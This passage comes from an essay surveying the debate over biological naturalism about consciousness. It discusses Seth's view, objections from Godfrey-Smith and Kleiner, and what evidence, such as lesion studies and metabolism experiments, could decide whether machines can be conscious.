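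The alien argument works well against anyone who thinks consciousness requires carbon or our particular proteins. It is weaker against Seth, because the aliens would presumably be alive. The objection about what consciousness does for us is more serious. Schwitzgebel reads Godfrey-Smith as defending the first version, but that reading is not entirely accurate. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith says that having a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence but a big difference to feeling. That is closer to the second version, so he also has to explain why feeling would depend on details that matter so little to thought.

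### Objections from Seth's commentators

Some critics who responded to Seth's article agree with his conclusion but not his reasons. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that biology matters but thinks Seth relies too much on prediction. His example is a male funnel-web spider, which can live safely in its den for years and keeps surprises to a minimum by staying there. But no female will come to him, so he has to leave to mate. If males that stay have no offspring, and one in ten of those that leave fathers 100, leaving produces an average of ten offspring, so natural selection will favour leaving despite the risk.

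Seth has answered similar objections by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same, since the spider in his den is in perfect health. He also describes corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea at a particular time. A coral never finds out whether it timed this well, so better timing can't reduce its future surprises. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that all behaviour serves prediction, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that feelings help an animal regulate its body.

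Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth lists aren't unique to life. Engineers already build robots with bodies, neuromorphic chips with continuous dynamics, and AI systems that use predictive processing. If biological naturalists tie consciousness to one of these properties, they may soon have to say that some machines are conscious. They could keep switching to whatever property machines still lack, but then their theory would only describe what machines can't yet do.

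Kleiner proposes redefining the view as the claim that no single formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. Since building a machine generally requires such a description, nobody could build a machine that was conscious because of its design. This definition avoids the dilemma but makes the view very hard to confirm, because even after many descriptions have failed, another might succeed.

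Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, takes the opposite view. It uses hybrids of living and engineered material, and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, to argue that nobody can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Seth draws on similar research to support his own position. He cites xenobots, clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and move in ways frogs never evolved to, as a sign of how much living matter can do.

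### What would count as evidence

Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, says the debate seems stuck and that it remains unclear what evidence would convincingly support biological naturalism. Part of the difficulty is that defenders of biological naturalism mean different things by it. Those who think consciousness requires being alive have to say what counts as life, unlike those who think it requires only a particular biological process, such as electrochemical signalling.

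Functionalists usually ask whether a system's information processing has the organisation their theories link to consciousness in people. Block, who takes both sides seriously, would be impressed by an AI that described a first-person point of view after training on text that contained none. A biological naturalist could still ask whether the program had only worked out what such a description would be like.

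In her 2026 keynote *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, Chirimuuta says Block is wrong to ask whether the role or the realiser determines consciousness, because the two can't be separated in living brains. She says that although the neuroscience isn't settled, the energy brains save by exploiting their material already rules out the claim that brain processes are independent of their medium. A functionalist could accept this about brain processes in general and still think that consciousness depends only on some more abstract feature of them.

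Researchers have developed ways to measure how well a system's coarse state predicts its own future. A simulation that leaves out detail depends on that prediction being good, so both sides should accept such measurements as relevant. Seth suspects that brains partly or wholly fail this test. Even if they do, a more detailed program could simulate the missing biology, so failing wouldn't show that a mind needs real biology.

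Studies of brain damage can test claims about the body's role in feeling. In 2013 Antonio Damasio and colleagues described a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain but still had the full range of feelings. The insula processes signals from the body, but so does the brainstem. The case therefore counts against theories that place all feeling in the insula, but not against Seth's theory.

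Testing whether living processes matter in their own right is much harder. The biochemist Nick Lane, for example, thinks that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply most of their energy. If he is right, a biological naturalist could say that consciousness depends on metabolism, and a functionalist could say that neurons short of energy stop carrying out the right computation. To decide between them, an experimenter would have to change the metabolism while keeping every spike the same. But the person's reports would then stay the same too, as with the chips that replace neurons, so they couldn't show which view was right.
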